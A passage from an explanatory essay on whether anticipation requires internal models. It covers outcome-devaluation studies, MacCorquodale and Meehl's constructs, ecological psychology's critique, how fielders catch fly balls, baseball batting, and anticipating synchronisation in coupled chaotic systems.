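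Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected instead that many participants had never stopped wanting the snack, since a person who is full may still collect chocolates to eat later. They replaced the food with money, so that pressing for the devalued outcome meant a loss, and trained 55 students for one day and 52 for three. The amount of training again made no difference, and most participants adjusted their responses. Those who did not were more often people for whom the devaluation had been less effective, and the same was true in a reanalysis of two earlier data sets. The researchers had wrongly predicted that everyone would fall into a single goal-directed group, and the correlation cannot rule out that a few participants had formed real habits. But it shows that persistence after devaluation is poor evidence of habit unless the experimenter has checked that each individual no longer wants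 the outcome.

The original effect stands despite this mixed record. When rats do press less for a food they have come to dislike, the drop still needs an explanation, however long the sensitivity lasts. But the mixed record does mean that nobody can tell what controls a practised movement just by watching it, and a professional's swing is among the most practised movements.

### A summary of behaviour or something in the animal

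Saying that the rat expects the food may be a strong claim or a weak one. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) made this precise by distinguishing two kinds of theoretical term. An *intervening variable* only summarises relations between observable things. Electrical resistance is an example, since stating a wire's resistance just means stating how much current will flow at a given voltage. Using a *hypothetical construct*, such as the electron, means claiming that some unobserved thing or process exists.

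Unlike an intervening variable, a hypothetical construct can be false even when the observed relations it explains hold. For a gas at constant temperature, for example, pressure multiplied by volume stays the same. One can derive this law from the hypothesis that gases consist of tiny colliding particles, but one cannot derive the particles from the law. The law could hold even if the particle theory were false, because the theory has what MacCorquodale and Meehl call "surplus meaning". An intervening variable has no surplus meaning, so if the observed relations hold, every statement about the variable is true, and the only remaining question is whether it is convenient.

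They took their main example from Hull, who calculated the strength of a habit by multiplying several terms together. One of these is

1 − e^(−*iN*)

where *N* is the number of rewards so far and *i* is a constant that sets the pace of learning. If *i* is 0.1, the term reaches 0.63 after 10 rewards and 0.95 after 30. Suppose we name it "cumulative reinforcement" and someone asks whether cumulative reinforcement really exists. As MacCorquodale and Meehl explain, this can only mean asking whether responding rises with the number of rewards in the way the formula describes. They add that one could regroup Hull's terms into fifteen equivalent sets of intervening variables, so the formula gives no reason to think that any one grouping corresponds to a part of the rat. But if Hull says that habit strength is also a condition of the nervous system, he could be mistaken even if all his predictions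 come true.

Tolman seems to have regarded expectancies as intervening variables. Historians often present *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men*, which he wrote as a lecture in 1947 and published in 1948, as marking when he came to believe in real mental representations. Delmore disputes this and quotes him writing in 1959 that notions such as beliefs, expectancies and representations were "merely an aid to thinking" and a way to predict behaviour. The lecture is harder to read that way, since Tolman said in it that something like a map gets established in the rat's brain, but his 1959 statement is clear about expectancies.

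Tolman's caution doesn't settle what his successors are entitled to claim. If an expectancy is a learned readiness that shows itself in behaviour, we can treat it as an intervening variable without saying anything about what happens inside the animal. The usual explanation of devaluation goes further. On that account, training leaves the rat with a record of which food follows pressing, the record survives while the rat learns to dislike that food elsewhere, and the record and the dislike combine when the lever returns. These are claims about unobserved events and their order, so an expectancy in this sense is a hypothetical construct. Adams and Dickinson accordingly discussed their results in terms of whether the learned association "encodes" the food.

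MacCorquodale and Meehl had no objection to hypothetical constructs, but they wanted psychologists to say openly when they were using them and to propose only processes that a nervous system could carry out. They complained that Freud's followers introduced "libido" as a general name for sexual needs and later described it as flowing and being dammed up, although the brain has no channels for such a fluid. "Expectancy" could change in the same way, from a name for the rat's sensitivity to devaluation into an inner picture of a pellet. MacCorquodale and Meehl thought the word "state" by itself was non-committal, since it specifies only that the conditions are internal.

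### The argument from absence

Some philosophers and engineers have argued for inner representations without relying on any particular experiment. In *Doing Without Representing?* (1994), Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio described certain problems as "representation-hungry". One kind requires an agent to deal with what is absent, non-existent or merely possible. Another requires it to respond in the same way to things that have little in common physically, such as all the objects in a room that were presents. Anticipation is a problem of the first kind. A future event cannot yet affect an animal's senses, so if the animal's behaviour suits that particular event, something already present must stand in for it.

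In *Anticipation in cybernetic systems* (2004), Lambert Schomaker, a specialist in artificial intelligence, gives an engineer's version of this argument by comparing control systems of increasing complexity. The simplest system's output depends only on its present input. The output of more complex systems also depends on their recent inputs and outputs, and the inertia of a physical device can carry those forward. But muscles respond with a delay, so a system that only reacts will always correct itself too late. It therefore needs to estimate its future inputs. Inertia can't carry forward inputs that haven't happened yet, so the system has to set aside internal "slots" in which to compute and store the estimates.

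Schomaker's main example is the jumping spider, which can leap more than fifty times its body length onto moving prey. It tracks the prey with its eyes, and he accepts that some theorists would explain the tracking without representations. The leap is different because the spider has to prepare it completely before take-off, aiming at a place the prey has not reached yet. Schomaker concludes that the spider must extract the prey's path and convert it into settings for its muscles.

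It is less clear that the spider needs a separate representation of where its prey will be. Suppose that its nerves simply aim the leap further ahead of the prey the faster the prey's image moves. With the right connections, the spider would land in the right place by responding to how the prey is moving now, without anything in it estimating the prey's future position. Schomaker could reply that the setting of the muscles is itself a representation, because he uses the word broadly. On his view, even James Watt's governor, a device that regulates the speed of a steam engine, represents aspects of its surroundings. But if a governor has representations, so does almost any mechanism that responds suitably to the world, and finding them in spiders is not much of a discovery.

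Devaluation is a better example for the argument from absence than the spider is. The spider can see its prey when it jumps, and the prey's present motion is physically linked to where it will be. A rat in an extinction test has no food in front of it, and the lever looks as it did before the food made the rat ill, so whatever connects the lever with the disliked food must already be in the rat. The batter awaiting the next pitch is in a similar position, except that the scoreboard and the pitcher's habits provide some clues. The argument therefore makes a strong case for an internal state left by earlier experience. To count as a representation of the food, that state must be shown to stand for the food, not merely to have effects appropriate to it.

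### Skinner's objection

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought that inner terms of this kind explain nothing. In *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?* (1950) he argued that if we explain an animal's behaviour by saying that it expects food, we then have to explain the expectancy instead. Such explanations are often circular as well. We say that a rat presses a lever because it expects food, but our only evidence that it expects food is that it presses the lever.

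Devaluation experiments show that explaining pressing by an expectancy is not circular. Before the illness, pressing alone could not show whether a rat expected a particular food or had formed a habit. After the food has made the rat ill, the expectancy hypothesis predicts less pressing and the habit hypothesis predicts that pressing will continue. The experimenter can state both predictions before the test. The expectancy prediction can fail, as it does for overtrained rats, which keep pressing. A term that only restated the pressing could not be tested in this way.

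Skinner could still reply that the prediction needs no expectancy. We can state as a law that animals press less when pressing has produced a food that was later followed by illness. This law mentions only observable events and predicts the same result. The reply is a good one, and it shows that devaluation alone cannot compel anyone to accept a hypothetical construct. MacCorquodale and Meehl noticed that Skinner's position was secure because he made no claims about inner events that a discovery could contradict.

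The reply needs more laws as the evidence grows. Suppose that a rat has learned three responses for the same food, and that there are four ways to change what the food is worth: illness, a full stomach, sugar and a new flavour. Skinner would need twelve laws to connect each change with each response. If all four changes act on a single value, and that value affects all three responses, seven connections are enough. The single value also predicts that any change which lowers one response will lower the others, which twelve separate laws do not predict. MacCorquodale and Meehl make a similar point about electric current, which we can measure by the silver it deposits or by the needle it deflects. The agreement between the two measurements is an empirical fact, not a matter of definition.

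But Skinner could also use the single value if he treated it as an intervening variable. To show that it corresponds to something in the rat, we would need evidence from inside the rat. Suppose rats with damage to one part of the brain still pressed at their usual rate, but did not press less when the food was devalued. This would support the idea of a separate record of the food, while Skinner could only add the damage to his list of conditions under which the law fails.

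## The ecological critique, and action guided without prediction

Skinner thought an expectancy added nothing to a good description of behaviour. Ecological psychologists have more specific complaints about inner models. They argue that explaining behaviour with a model takes for granted the knowledge the model ought to explain, that we seem to need a model only because we think of the present as an instant, and that psychologists who assume a model stop looking for the information people actually use. One can accept any of these complaints without the others.

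### Borrowed knowledge

Turvey ends his *Lectures on Perception* (2019), according to *Lecture 26*, with a passage from James Gibson's 1979 book. Gibson wrote that explanations based on sensory inputs all come down to one claim: "In order to perceive the world, one must already have ideas about it." Suppose the light reaching a fielder's eyes carries too little information to show him where a ball is going, so his brain has to add some knowledge of how balls fly. We then have to explain where that knowledge came from. If he learned it by watching earlier balls, then on this theory he already needed it to see how they flew. Gibson thought it made no difference if the knowledge was innate, since we would still be assuming the kind of knowledge we were trying to explain. Turvey calls this a loan of intelligence, meaning that the theory relies on intelligence it can never explain.

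The complaint is older than ecological psychology. Segundo-Ortin and Raja describe how William James raised it in 1890 against Helmholtz, who held that we build perceived space by unconscious inference from sensations that have no spatial properties. James asked how combining such sensations could produce a spatial quality that none of them had. He thought Helmholtz had left this unclear and was relying on unexplained powers of the mind.

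The argument works against a theory that gives the perceiver the knowledge it is meant to explain, but it works less well against the learning models that psychologists fitted to the racquetball players. A Rescorla–Wagner learner has to register which side each ball came from, but it can start with any estimate of the odds and still end up close to the true ones. Similarly, a child can see where a ball is now without knowing where it will be in a second, so she could learn how balls fall by watching them land. Gibson could still ask how she sees where the ball is now, but that is a different question from how she learned to predict.

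Ecological psychologists also have to explain how animals come to respond to the useful patterns in light and ignore the others. If they can appeal to evolution and learning, their opponents can too.

### How long the present lasts

The argument from absence is that a future event cannot yet affect the senses, so something inside the animal must stand in for it. Turvey rejects the underlying assumption that the senses register only a single instant. If they did, they would miss motion as well as the future, since a photograph of a ball does not show which way it is going. A perceiver who picks up change over a quarter of a second is not confined to what Turvey calls the "knife-edge" present. The laws of motion connect the early part of a ball's flight with the rest, so a pattern in the early part can be information about where the ball will go.

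One of Turvey's examples is a surface coming into view from behind another. As you walk past a tree, more and more of the wall behind it appears at the edge of the trunk. The way the wall's texture appears there is information that the wall continues behind the trunk and that more of it is about to come into view.

This is a good answer for events already under way, such as the movement of the jumping spider's prey. But it has two limits. First, to respond to a change that takes a quarter of a second, a perceiver must be affected by the earlier light as well as the later, so it still needs an internal state, though not necessarily a representation. Second, the information covers what will happen only until the event ends. *Lecture 26* accepts this second limit, which makes it important to decide where one event ends and another begins.

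### The search for better information

Ecological psychologists say that useful information is often hard to find, and that researchers who assume people act by prediction will not look for it. A psychologist who supposes that a fielder simulates the ball's flight, for example, has little reason to ask what information in the light could have guided him, because the simulation can make up for whatever information is missing.

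Even if the ecological critics are right that assuming inner models can make researchers lazy, that doesn't show there are no inner models. Researchers who have ruled out models may also fail to test for them. Still, the critique has been useful as advice at least once, in work on how fielders catch high balls.

### Running to a fly ball

To catch a ball hit high into the outfield, a fielder has to run to where it will come down. *On strong anticipation* (Stepp and Turvey, 2009) contrasts two ways he might do it. In an analytic solution, he encodes the ball's position and speed, works out its flight by some equivalent of Newton's mechanics, and translates the result into a place and a time. Nobody supposes that fielders do this with numbers, but an internal model would have the same structure. In the other solution, he gets to the ball without working out where it will land.

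The second solution depends on a fact about the ball's elevation angle, which is how far above the horizontal the fielder has to look to see it. Suppose the ball starts at eye height with upward speed *v* and constant horizontal speed *u*, and ignore air resistance. After *t* seconds its height above eye level is

*y* = *vt* − *gt*²/2

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The ball returns to eye level at time *T* = 2*v*/*g*, so we can replace *v* with *gT*/2 and write the height as *gt*(*T* − *t*)/2. A fielder standing at the landing point is a horizontal distance *u*(*T* − *t*) from the ball. The tangent of the elevation angle is the height divided by this distance:

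tan α = [*gt*(*T* − *t*)/2] / [*u*(*T* − *t*)] = *gt*/(2*u*)

The time remaining cancels out, so the tangent rises at a constant rate of *g*/(2*u*). If *u* is 20 metres per second, the rate is 9.81/40, or about 0.245 per second, however high the ball goes.

A fielder standing anywhere else along the ball's line of flight sees something different. The table gives the tangent for a ball that travels at this horizontal speed and lands 80 metres away after four seconds.

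| Time since the hit | Fielder at the landing point | Fielder 10 m too deep | Fielder 10 m too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 2 seconds | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 3 seconds | 0.74 | 0.49 | 1.47 |

Chapman showed in 1968 that the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rises more and more slowly if the fielder is too deep, and faster and faster if he is too close. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* gives the resulting rule. If the optical acceleration is zero, the ball will reach the fielder. If it is positive, the ball will pass over him, and if it is negative, the ball will land in front of him.

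So he can run forward when the rise slows and backward when it speeds up. Suppose he keeps the tangent rising at a constant rate *c*. His horizontal distance from the ball is then its height divided by *ct*, which comes to *g*(*T* − *t*)/(2*c*). This shrinks to zero at time *T*, when the ball comes down to eye level. The fielder who started 10 metres too deep would reach the ball by running forward at a steady 2.5 metres per second, and he would see the tangent rise by about 0.218 per second. Any constant rate will bring him to the ball, so he doesn't need to know either figure, the landing point or the strength of gravity.

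The strategy does not require a parabolic path. McLeod and Dienes (1996) plotted balls slowed by air resistance, which do not follow one. If the tangent is still rising steadily when the ball's height reaches zero, its distance from the fielder must also be zero, whatever path it took. The fielder can no longer run at a constant speed, however, and he will miss if he can't run fast enough.

In practice the fielder also needs time to see what the ball is doing. Kistemaker, Faber and Beek (2009), in *Catching fly balls*, pointed out that studies supporting the strategy had ignored the catcher's own acceleration and the delay between seeing and moving. McLeod and Dienes found that a fielder started running in the correct direction within 840 milliseconds for 74 per cent of catches. That is quick, given how little there is to see by then. In the example, the tangent seen by the fielder who is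 too deep rises only about 3 per cent less in the second 420 milliseconds than in the first.

### Balls that fall in straight lines

A fielder who runs to a predicted landing point and one who runs so as to cancel the ball's optical acceleration would often take similar paths to an ordinary fly ball. Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, therefore tested the two strategies with balls that flew in physically impossible ways. Eight baseball and four softball players from university teams wore headsets and ran after virtual balls in a room 40 feet square. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown study uses virtual reality to challenge popular baseball lore* (2010), the computer made some balls come down in a straight line instead of a curve.

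An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose the four-second ball in the table reaches its highest point, then falls in a straight line at constant speed and lands at the usual place and time. A fielder who had predicted the landing point and was already there would have no reason to move. From there, the ball would be coming straight at him, so its elevation angle would stop rising. A fielder who was cancelling optical acceleration would therefore start forward and then have to come back. To cancel it perfectly, he would have to run about 7 metres in and back within two seconds, which nobody could do, so a real player would make a smaller version of the same mistake.

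The players behaved as if they were cancelling optical acceleration. They tracked the altered balls continuously and ran forward or backward to compensate (Brown University, 2010). The researchers concluded that a continuous coupling of vision to movement guides the catch without requiring an internal model of the ball's trajectory (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2010).

The experiment is good evidence that fielders don't predict the landing point once and run there. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they keep revising a prediction, because a fielder doing that would also change direction when the ball moved oddly.

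The results also counted against a rival strategy that does not require prediction. Michael McBeath and colleagues had proposed in 1995 that fielders keep the ball's image moving along a straight line. In their abstract, reprinted in *How baseball outfielders determine where to run to catch fly balls* (ncbi rofl, 2010), they argued that people seem unable to judge accelerations accurately, so fielders turn a problem about time into one about space. For a ball hit to one side, the fielder runs so that the tangents of its vertical and horizontal angles grow in proportion. He then has to judge whether a path is straight, which may be easier than judging whether a speed is constant. But the strategy cannot guide him to a ball hit directly at him, because the ball's image has no sideways movement.

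Either strategy would be *prospective control*, in which a performer reaches a future result by continuously adjusting to current information. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* points out that neither strategy requires the fielder to predict anything about the ball's future location.

Fielders' mistakes also suggest that they follow optical cues. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008) describes very high hits with so much spin that their paths can loop near the top, and infielders often waver beneath them. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite these hits as an extreme case in which fielders still cancel optical acceleration. The wavering would make sense if the fielder was following a cue that the spin had made misleading. But a fielder with a simple inner model of ordinary balls would probably waver too, since the model would keep giving the wrong landing point.

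### A fielder who allows for gravity

A later experiment tested a model that does keep revising its prediction. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, showed that the light reaching a fielder is enough to estimate where and when a ball will land if he can also rely on two constants, the strength of gravity and the size of the ball. At the start of the flight, the time remaining is

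time remaining = 2*s* × (rate of change of elevation angle) / (*g* × apparent size)

where *s* is the ball's diameter and its apparent size is the angle it takes up in the field of view. A football 22 centimetres across, 40 metres away, has an apparent size of 0.0055 radians. If its elevation angle is rising at 0.43 radians per second, it will be back at eye level in about 3.5 seconds. The fielder can update this estimate as he runs, along with a similar one for the landing place, and set his speed accordingly.

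The model is testable because someone who uses the wrong value of *g* will get the wrong answer. Aguado and López-Moliner had 12 people run to virtual footballs, with gravity at its normal strength or 10 per cent stronger or weaker. Each ball was headed for a point 3 metres from where the participant started, and it disappeared after 90 per cent of its flight. Participants went to where they thought it would land and pressed a button when they thought it would arrive, without learning whether they were right.

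Stronger gravity made the participants' paths bend further away from the ball. A controller that cancelled optical acceleration predicted the opposite for balls landing in front of the participants, and adding adjustable parameters did not correct this. The predictive model reproduced the change, and it fitted best when its value of *g* was weighted 19 per cent to Earth's gravity and 81 per cent to the simulated gravity. Someone who relied entirely on Earth's gravity would have overestimated a 3.5-second flight in the stronger gravity by 350 milliseconds, compared with about 60 milliseconds for someone who used the fitted mixture.

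These results count against a control rule that ignores gravity, at least for these participants. The analysis covers 11 of the 12 people tested, because one had unusable eye-tracking data. Nothing suggests that they were practised fielders like those in the earlier test. Aguado and López-Moliner acknowledge that in normal gravity their model and optical acceleration cancellation make almost the same predictions. The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other, and the earlier one could not have ruled out this kind of prediction.

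It is less clear that the participants had an inner model of gravity. The estimate of time is a ratio of two optical quantities multiplied by a constant. A nervous system could respond to the ratio with a fixed strength, set by a lifetime of seeing objects fall, without separately estimating *g*. Aguado and López-Moliner lean towards treating gravity as an environmental constraint rather than something the visual system represents.

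We can also make the opposite mistake, because a planner can look as if it is following a simple rule. *Computational elements of natural vision* discusses a model that treats catching as a control problem with uncertain observations. As Aguado and López-Moliner describe it, the simulated catcher switches between tracking the ball and predicting its flight, depending on how uncertain its observations are and how long the ball is in the air.

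### Losing sight of the ball

Prospective control needs information to adjust to, so it should fail when the performer can't see. In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays turned his back on a long fly ball, ran straight to the centre-field fence and caught the ball over his shoulder. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* describes an opposing view that takes Mays as typical. On this view, fielders look at the ball, predict where it will land, run there as fast as they can and wait. Brown University's account of the Fink experiment suggests that Mays may have been lucky, and points out that the catch is famous because fielders so rarely turn their backs. But a fielder who relies on cancelling optical acceleration gets no guidance while he is looking at the fence, so if such catches succeed more often than luck would explain, something else must guide him.

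One possible compromise is that people use current vision when they have it and rougher strategies when they don't. Zhao (2015), in *Locomotor Interception of a Moving Target*, studied people trying to intercept a target whose speed changed. With practice, they developed an expectancy and adjusted their heading before the change. Afterwards, they adjusted to the target's new motion if they could still see it, and turned by a constant angle if it was hidden. Zhao concluded that they relied mainly on current vision, and found no evidence of an internal model of the target's motion. A learned habit of turning by a certain amount is cruder than a simulation of the hidden target, although it still depends on earlier experience.

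Aguado and López-Moliner's participants also relied more on what they already knew once the ball was out of sight. Their errors in timing its arrival fitted a value of *g* about half Earth's gravity, compared with 19 per cent while they were running. They pressed too early for larger balls and too late for smaller ones, as people would if they assumed the normal size. So the case for some kind of internal estimate is stronger when people can't see the ball, but we can't assume that they use the same estimate when they can.

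A fielder also has to decide whether to run for the ball. Whether a ball is catchable depends on how fast that fielder can run, which makes catchability an affordance. Fajen, Riley and Turvey (2009), in *Information, affordances, and the control of action in sport*, argue that affordances allow the moment-to-moment control of fast play. But the rule for cancelling acceleration only determines which way a fielder should run. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, asked whether the rule could also explain judgements of catchability if it took the fielder's maximum speed and acceleration into account, and concluded that people do not base those judgements on it. Some other information may explain them.

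### Adjusting the swing

A fielder has several seconds to correct himself, but a batter has less than half a second. Gray (2021), in *Approaches to Visual-motor Control in Baseball Batting*, observed that researchers have therefore always presumed that a swing must be model-based. They also presumed that it is open-loop, meaning that the batter sets it in advance and does not correct it once it starts.

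Gray disagreed, arguing that batters keep adjusting through much of the pitch. SABR finds an experiment by Katsumata especially compelling. College players hit balls from a pitching machine while he timed the step, the landing of the foot and the swing of the bat. The timing varied more early in the movement than later. If each part followed the last according to a fixed plan, errors in the step would carry over into the swing. The errors shrank instead, so something was correcting them during the movement.

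A batter could make this correction without using the sight of the ball. If he had already estimated when the ball would arrive, he could feel that he had stepped late and hurry the rest of the movement to keep to his estimate. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to change the ball's flight after the step, as Fink and colleagues changed the descent of the fly balls. Research on simpler movements makes visual correction more plausible. According to *Goal-Directed Reaching*, many studies have found that even the fast opening phase of a reach is less ballistic than psychologists used to think.

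An experiment by Higuchi and colleagues suggests the opposite. They blocked college players' vision starting either 150 milliseconds after a pitching machine released the ball or 150 milliseconds before it arrived. The bat met the ball in nearly the same place as when the batters saw the whole pitch. The first 150 milliseconds therefore seem to be enough, but the machine threw at only two speeds, about 72 and 91 miles per hour, so the batters had much less to find out than they would against a live pitcher. In a study by Saijo and colleagues, professionals who also saw only the first 150 milliseconds kept their timing but aimed the bat less well. A plausible reading of the two studies is that batters time their swing from the early flight, and later vision helps them aim when the pitches are varied enough.

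Batters' eye movements look more like prediction. In a *predictive saccade*, the eyes jump to a place the ball has not reached yet. Kishita and colleagues studied six Japanese professionals and, separately, nine college players, and found a predictive saccade on every pitch. The professionals' eyes jumped 80 to 220 milliseconds before contact. The college players' eyes jumped before the ball was moving too fast for them to follow, and the timing of the jump varied with the moment of contact and the turn of the hips, not with the ball's speed or distance. So their eyes weren't jumping merely because they had lost the ball.

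Other researchers, including Higuchi's group and Fogt's, have found no such saccades in batters who hit well, so batting cannot depend on them. SABR's review adds that the saccades often come too late to change the swing and suggests that they mainly help batters predict later pitches. An ecological psychologist could also accept that a batter's eyes move to the ball's future position without concluding that he has an internal model, because the flight so far may already specify that position. The timing of the professionals' saccades is harder to explain this way, because it depended on what they knew before the pitch. Their saccades came later for a fastball when they knew one was coming than when it might have been a curveball.

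### Before the pitcher lets go

All this evidence concerns a ball that is already moving. The batter who has seen three fastballs is preparing for a ball that is still in the pitcher's glove, so he can't cancel its optical acceleration or follow its image. If ecological psychologists can explain only how he responds to a pitch after its release, they haven't explained how he expects one.

One reply is that the event starts before the release. The pitcher's arm, wrist and fingers give the ball its speed and spin, so his movement is physically connected with the flight and can be information about it in the strict ecological sense. Batters seem to look in the right place for this information. SABR describes one study in which college batters looked at the pitcher's elbow as he released the ball, while non-experts looked at his shoulder and trunk. In another, college batters watched the arm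 and the release point, while non-experts watched the head and face.

On this reply, the batter's information starts earlier, with the pitcher's delivery. How much of it the batter can use depends on how well the pitcher disguises the pitch, and some giveaways, like the height of Tyler Glasnow's glove, are habits rather than lawful relations. More seriously, people form expectancies even when there is no delivery to watch, as the racquetball players did in front of a blank wall.

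Another reply is to treat the event as longer than a single pitch. A melody is one event although its notes are separate, and perhaps a turn at bat is one event made up of several pitches. Turvey's account allows information about an event to cover parts of it that have not happened yet, so the earlier pitches might be information about the next one.

But Turvey relies on laws to connect the parts of an event, and nothing like a law of motion connects one pitch with the next. Consecutive major-league pitches are only weakly correlated, and a pitcher can change his mind. Earlier pitches may show a batter what this pitcher tends to do, which is useful, but they do not specify the next pitch the way the first half of a fly ball's path specifies the second half. An ecological psychologist who replied that people often act on merely reliable information would have to give up the claim that laws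 guarantee what the batter perceives, and that claim was supposed to make inference unnecessary.

The batter also can no longer see the earlier pitches, whereas a fielder can watch a fly ball throughout its flight. So apart from what the scoreboard shows, the earlier pitches can prepare the batter only through a lasting change in him, even if they count as a single extended event. Ecological psychologists can describe this change as a new calibration of his swing and deny that it is a record of the pitches.

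Neither reply covers expectancies that come from what people tell one another. Hearing about a pitcher's tendencies helped Gray's expert batters at once, before they had seen the sequence of pitches. The sound of the words has no lawful connection with how a ball spins.

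## Anticipation through coupling

A fielder who cancels optical acceleration can meet a ball without predicting where it will land, but his strategy depends on how balls look in flight. Ecological psychologists would have a stronger case if many kinds of system could anticipate events without a model. Stepp and Turvey tried to show this using a distinction from the systems theorist Daniel Dubois. *Weak anticipation* comes from an internal model of the thing anticipated, whereas *strong anticipation* comes from the system's lawful coupling to that thing, without a model of it.

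They use "anticipation" in a narrow sense. One process anticipates another if it takes the same course slightly earlier, as a hand might stay just ahead of a moving target. They don't consider the kind where someone leaves an umbrella by the door because it may rain tomorrow.

Schomaker argued that delays force a system to estimate its future inputs. In *Anticipating synchronization as an alternative to the internal model*, Stepp and Turvey (2008) suggested that delays might instead help compensate for themselves.

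### How a receiver runs ahead

They relied on a phenomenon called *anticipating synchronisation*, which the physicist Henning Voss described in 2000. It involves a driver, *x*, and a receiver, *y*. The driver affects the receiver, but the receiver has no effect on the driver:

*x*′(*t*) = *f*(*x*(*t*))

*y*′(*t*) = *f*(*y*(*t*)) + *k*(*x*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − τ))

Here *x*′ and *y*′ are rates of change, and *f* is the rule for how each system changes when left alone. The receiver also has a coupling term, which depends on the difference between the driver's present state and the receiver's state a short time τ ago. The constant *k* sets how strongly the receiver responds to that difference.

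Suppose that the receiver is always where the driver will be after a time τ, so that *y*(*t*) = *x*(*t* + τ). Then the receiver's earlier state was

*y*(*t* − τ) = *x*(*t* − τ + τ) = *x*(*t*)

This is the driver's present state, so the coupling term is zero and the receiver's equation reduces to *y*′(*t*) = *f*(*y*(*t*)). The driver obeys the same rule at every moment, including *t* + τ, so *x*′(*t* + τ) = *f*(*x*(*t* + τ)). The two equations agree, so *y*(*t*) = *x*(*t* + τ) is a solution, in which the receiver runs ahead of the driver by τ.

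A receiver can get ahead by reacting only to the present and the past because the coupling compares the driver's present position with the receiver's earlier one, and these match only when the receiver is ahead. Suppose the driver is a dot moving across a screen at 10 centimetres per second, and the receiver is a second dot that moves at the same speed when left alone. Let τ be half a second and *k* be 1 per second. If the dots have been travelling level, the receiver's position half a second ago is 5 centimetres behind the driver's present position. The coupling term therefore adds 5 centimetres per second to the receiver's speed, and the receiver pulls ahead. After a slight overshoot, it settles 5 centimetres in front, where its position half a second ago matches the driver's position now and the coupling term is zero.

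The example also shows why long delays destroy the lead. The coupling changes the receiver's present speed in response to an error that is already τ old. The remaining error, *e*, changes at the rate −*k* × *e*(*t* − τ), and by a standard result it dies away only if *k*τ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. With a delay of two seconds, the receiver would go on correcting long after the error had gone, and its swings would keep growing.

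### Chaotic drivers

A dot moving at a constant speed is easy to predict, so running ahead of it is not much of an achievement. Chaotic systems are harder. They follow exact rules, but small differences in their starting state grow so quickly that long-range forecasts fail. Stepp and Turvey simulated a pair of Rössler systems, a standard example of chaos in which three variables trace an irregular looping path. The driver's rules were

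*x*₁′ = −*x*₂ − *x*₃

*x*₂′ = *x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂

*x*₃′ = 0.1 + *x*₃(*x*₁ − 14)

The receiver followed the same rules as the driver, with the coupling term added only to the first. With *k* = 1 and τ = 0.6, about a tenth of the time the driver takes for one loop, the receiver came to run ahead of the driver. It did so even in the third variable, which spikes sharply and irregularly and had no direct connection with the driver.

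Real devices behave this way too. Stepp and Turvey reproduce measurements from a 2001 experiment by Sivaprakasam and colleagues, in which chaotic fluctuations in the brightness of a receiving laser came just before those of the laser driving it. In that set-up the delay was in the driver, which fed its light back into itself. The light it emitted at any moment therefore helped cause what it did slightly later, and that light reached the receiver before it returned to the driver.

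In their simulations, Stepp and Turvey found that anticipation broke down as the delay grew. Ortiz del Campo, Galla and Toral (2026), in *Anticipated synchronization in systems with distributed delay*, studied this breakdown in a simpler pair of systems, damped oscillators, which gradually come to rest when left alone. They gave the receiver two feedback delays, 0.2 time units apart. When the delays averaged 0.8, the receiver ran ahead of the driver. At 1.1 both came to rest without synchronising, and at 1.4 the receiver's swings grew without limit.

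Signals in a nervous system probably travel by many routes with different delays, so it matters whether anticipation requires a single delay. Ortiz del Campo and colleagues found that a spread of delays generally rules out exact anticipation but allows an approximate form, with a lead close to the average delay. A chain of receivers can also extend the lead beyond τ. *Analytical Investigation of Anticipating Synchronization in time-delayed and Cascaded Systems* shows that a second receiver, driven by the first, can run ahead of the original driver by 2τ.

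The receiver's own dynamics will rarely match the driver's exactly. If the driver dot moves at speed *v* and the receiver dot has a different speed *w* when left alone, the receiver's final lead is *v*τ − (*v* − *w*)/*k*. With the driver at 10 centimetres per second and the same coupling and delay as before, this gives:

| Receiver's own speed | Final position |
|---|---|
| 12 cm per second | 7 cm ahead |
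| 10 cm per second | 5 cm ahead |
| 8 cm per second | 3 cm ahead |
| 5 cm per second | level |
| 0 | 5 cm behind |

Mismatched Rössler systems also anticipated less reliably. Stepp and Turvey changed the receiver's three parameters from 0.1, 0.1 and 14 to 0.2, 0.2 and 5.7. The receiver still anticipated the other system over a wide range of delays and coupling strengths, but the highest contour on their map of correlations dropped from 0.99 to 0.8.

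Stepp and Turvey also cut the connection between driver and receiver. A receiver that differed slightly from its driver, with one parameter at 0.13 instead of 0.1, kept running ahead for a while and then drifted away. They compare this to daily rhythms, which often last for a time in constant light or darkness and then fade. In constant red light, for example, a chicken's heart rate, movement and body temperature gradually lose their usual timing relative to one another. When Stepp and Turvey switched a receiver from one driver to another, it took time to start running ahead of the new one, much as a traveller's body takes time to adjust to a new time zone.

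The receiver makes errors when the driver changes suddenly. In one simulation, a chaotic driver abruptly changed course and the receiver went badly wrong, which Stepp and Turvey liken to an incorrect prediction followed by surprise. Likewise, if the driver dot stopped suddenly, the receiver dot would already be 5 centimetres past the stopping place and still moving.

### Whether the receiver contains a model

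An obvious objection is that the receiver does have a model of the driver, because both follow the rule *f*. Stepp and Turvey give the Kalman filter as a classic example of weak anticipation, since it runs a model of a process forward and corrects it against measurements. The receiver's equation has the same structure, with *f*(*y*) running forward and the coupling term making the corrections. Stepp and Turvey correctly point out that the coupling term is not a model of either system and does not contain the dynamics of either, but a critic would look for the model in *f*(*y*).

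An observer could use the receiver as a model. *Synchronization of Chaos* (2017), a review of the physics, notes that one can precisely predict a chaotic driver's future state from its receiver.

Stepp and Turvey reply that strong anticipation belongs to the whole coupled system, whereas in weak anticipation an agent with an internal model predicts something separate from itself. They argue that in the strong case neither the driver nor the receiver anticipates anything alone, and that separating the equations destroys the ability. But in their simulation, the receiver kept running ahead for a while after they cut the connection, and it would have done so for longer if its parameters had matched the driver's more closely. We would expect the same of an internal model, since a more accurate model can go longer without fresh measurements.

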